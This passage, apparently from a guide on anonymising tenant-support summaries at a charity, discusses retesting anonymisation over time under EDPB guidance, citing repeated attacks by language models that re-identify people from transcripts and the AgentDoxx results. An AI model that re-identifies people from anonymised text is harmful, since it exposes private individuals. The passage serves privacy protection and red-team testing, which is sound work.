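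A pipeline that passes the test also needs retesting over time. The EDPB expects assessments to consider foreseeable advances in technology, and recommends repeating them because the likelihood of identification tends to grow. Time alone made little difference when Li and colleagues attacked the same 17 transcripts with the same models in spring and again in July. The outcome differed in 4 of 51 cases, compared with 3 when they repeated the attack on the same day. A new model can change the outcome much more, as the AgentDoxx results indicated. The charity should test again whenever it changes its model, tools or filter, and whenever a much stronger attacker becomes available. A leak can also end anonymity suddenly if it exposes something the assessment assumed was secret, such as the table that links PERSON_1 to a name.

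The team can check whether old text is still safe without rerunning the pipeline, by keeping the invented sessions and giving them to each new attacker. If an attacker names tenants from sessions that passed a year ago, real summaries from the same period have probably become identifiable too. Under the EDPB draft, those summaries would then count as personal data again, and the charity would be accountable for any further use of them.
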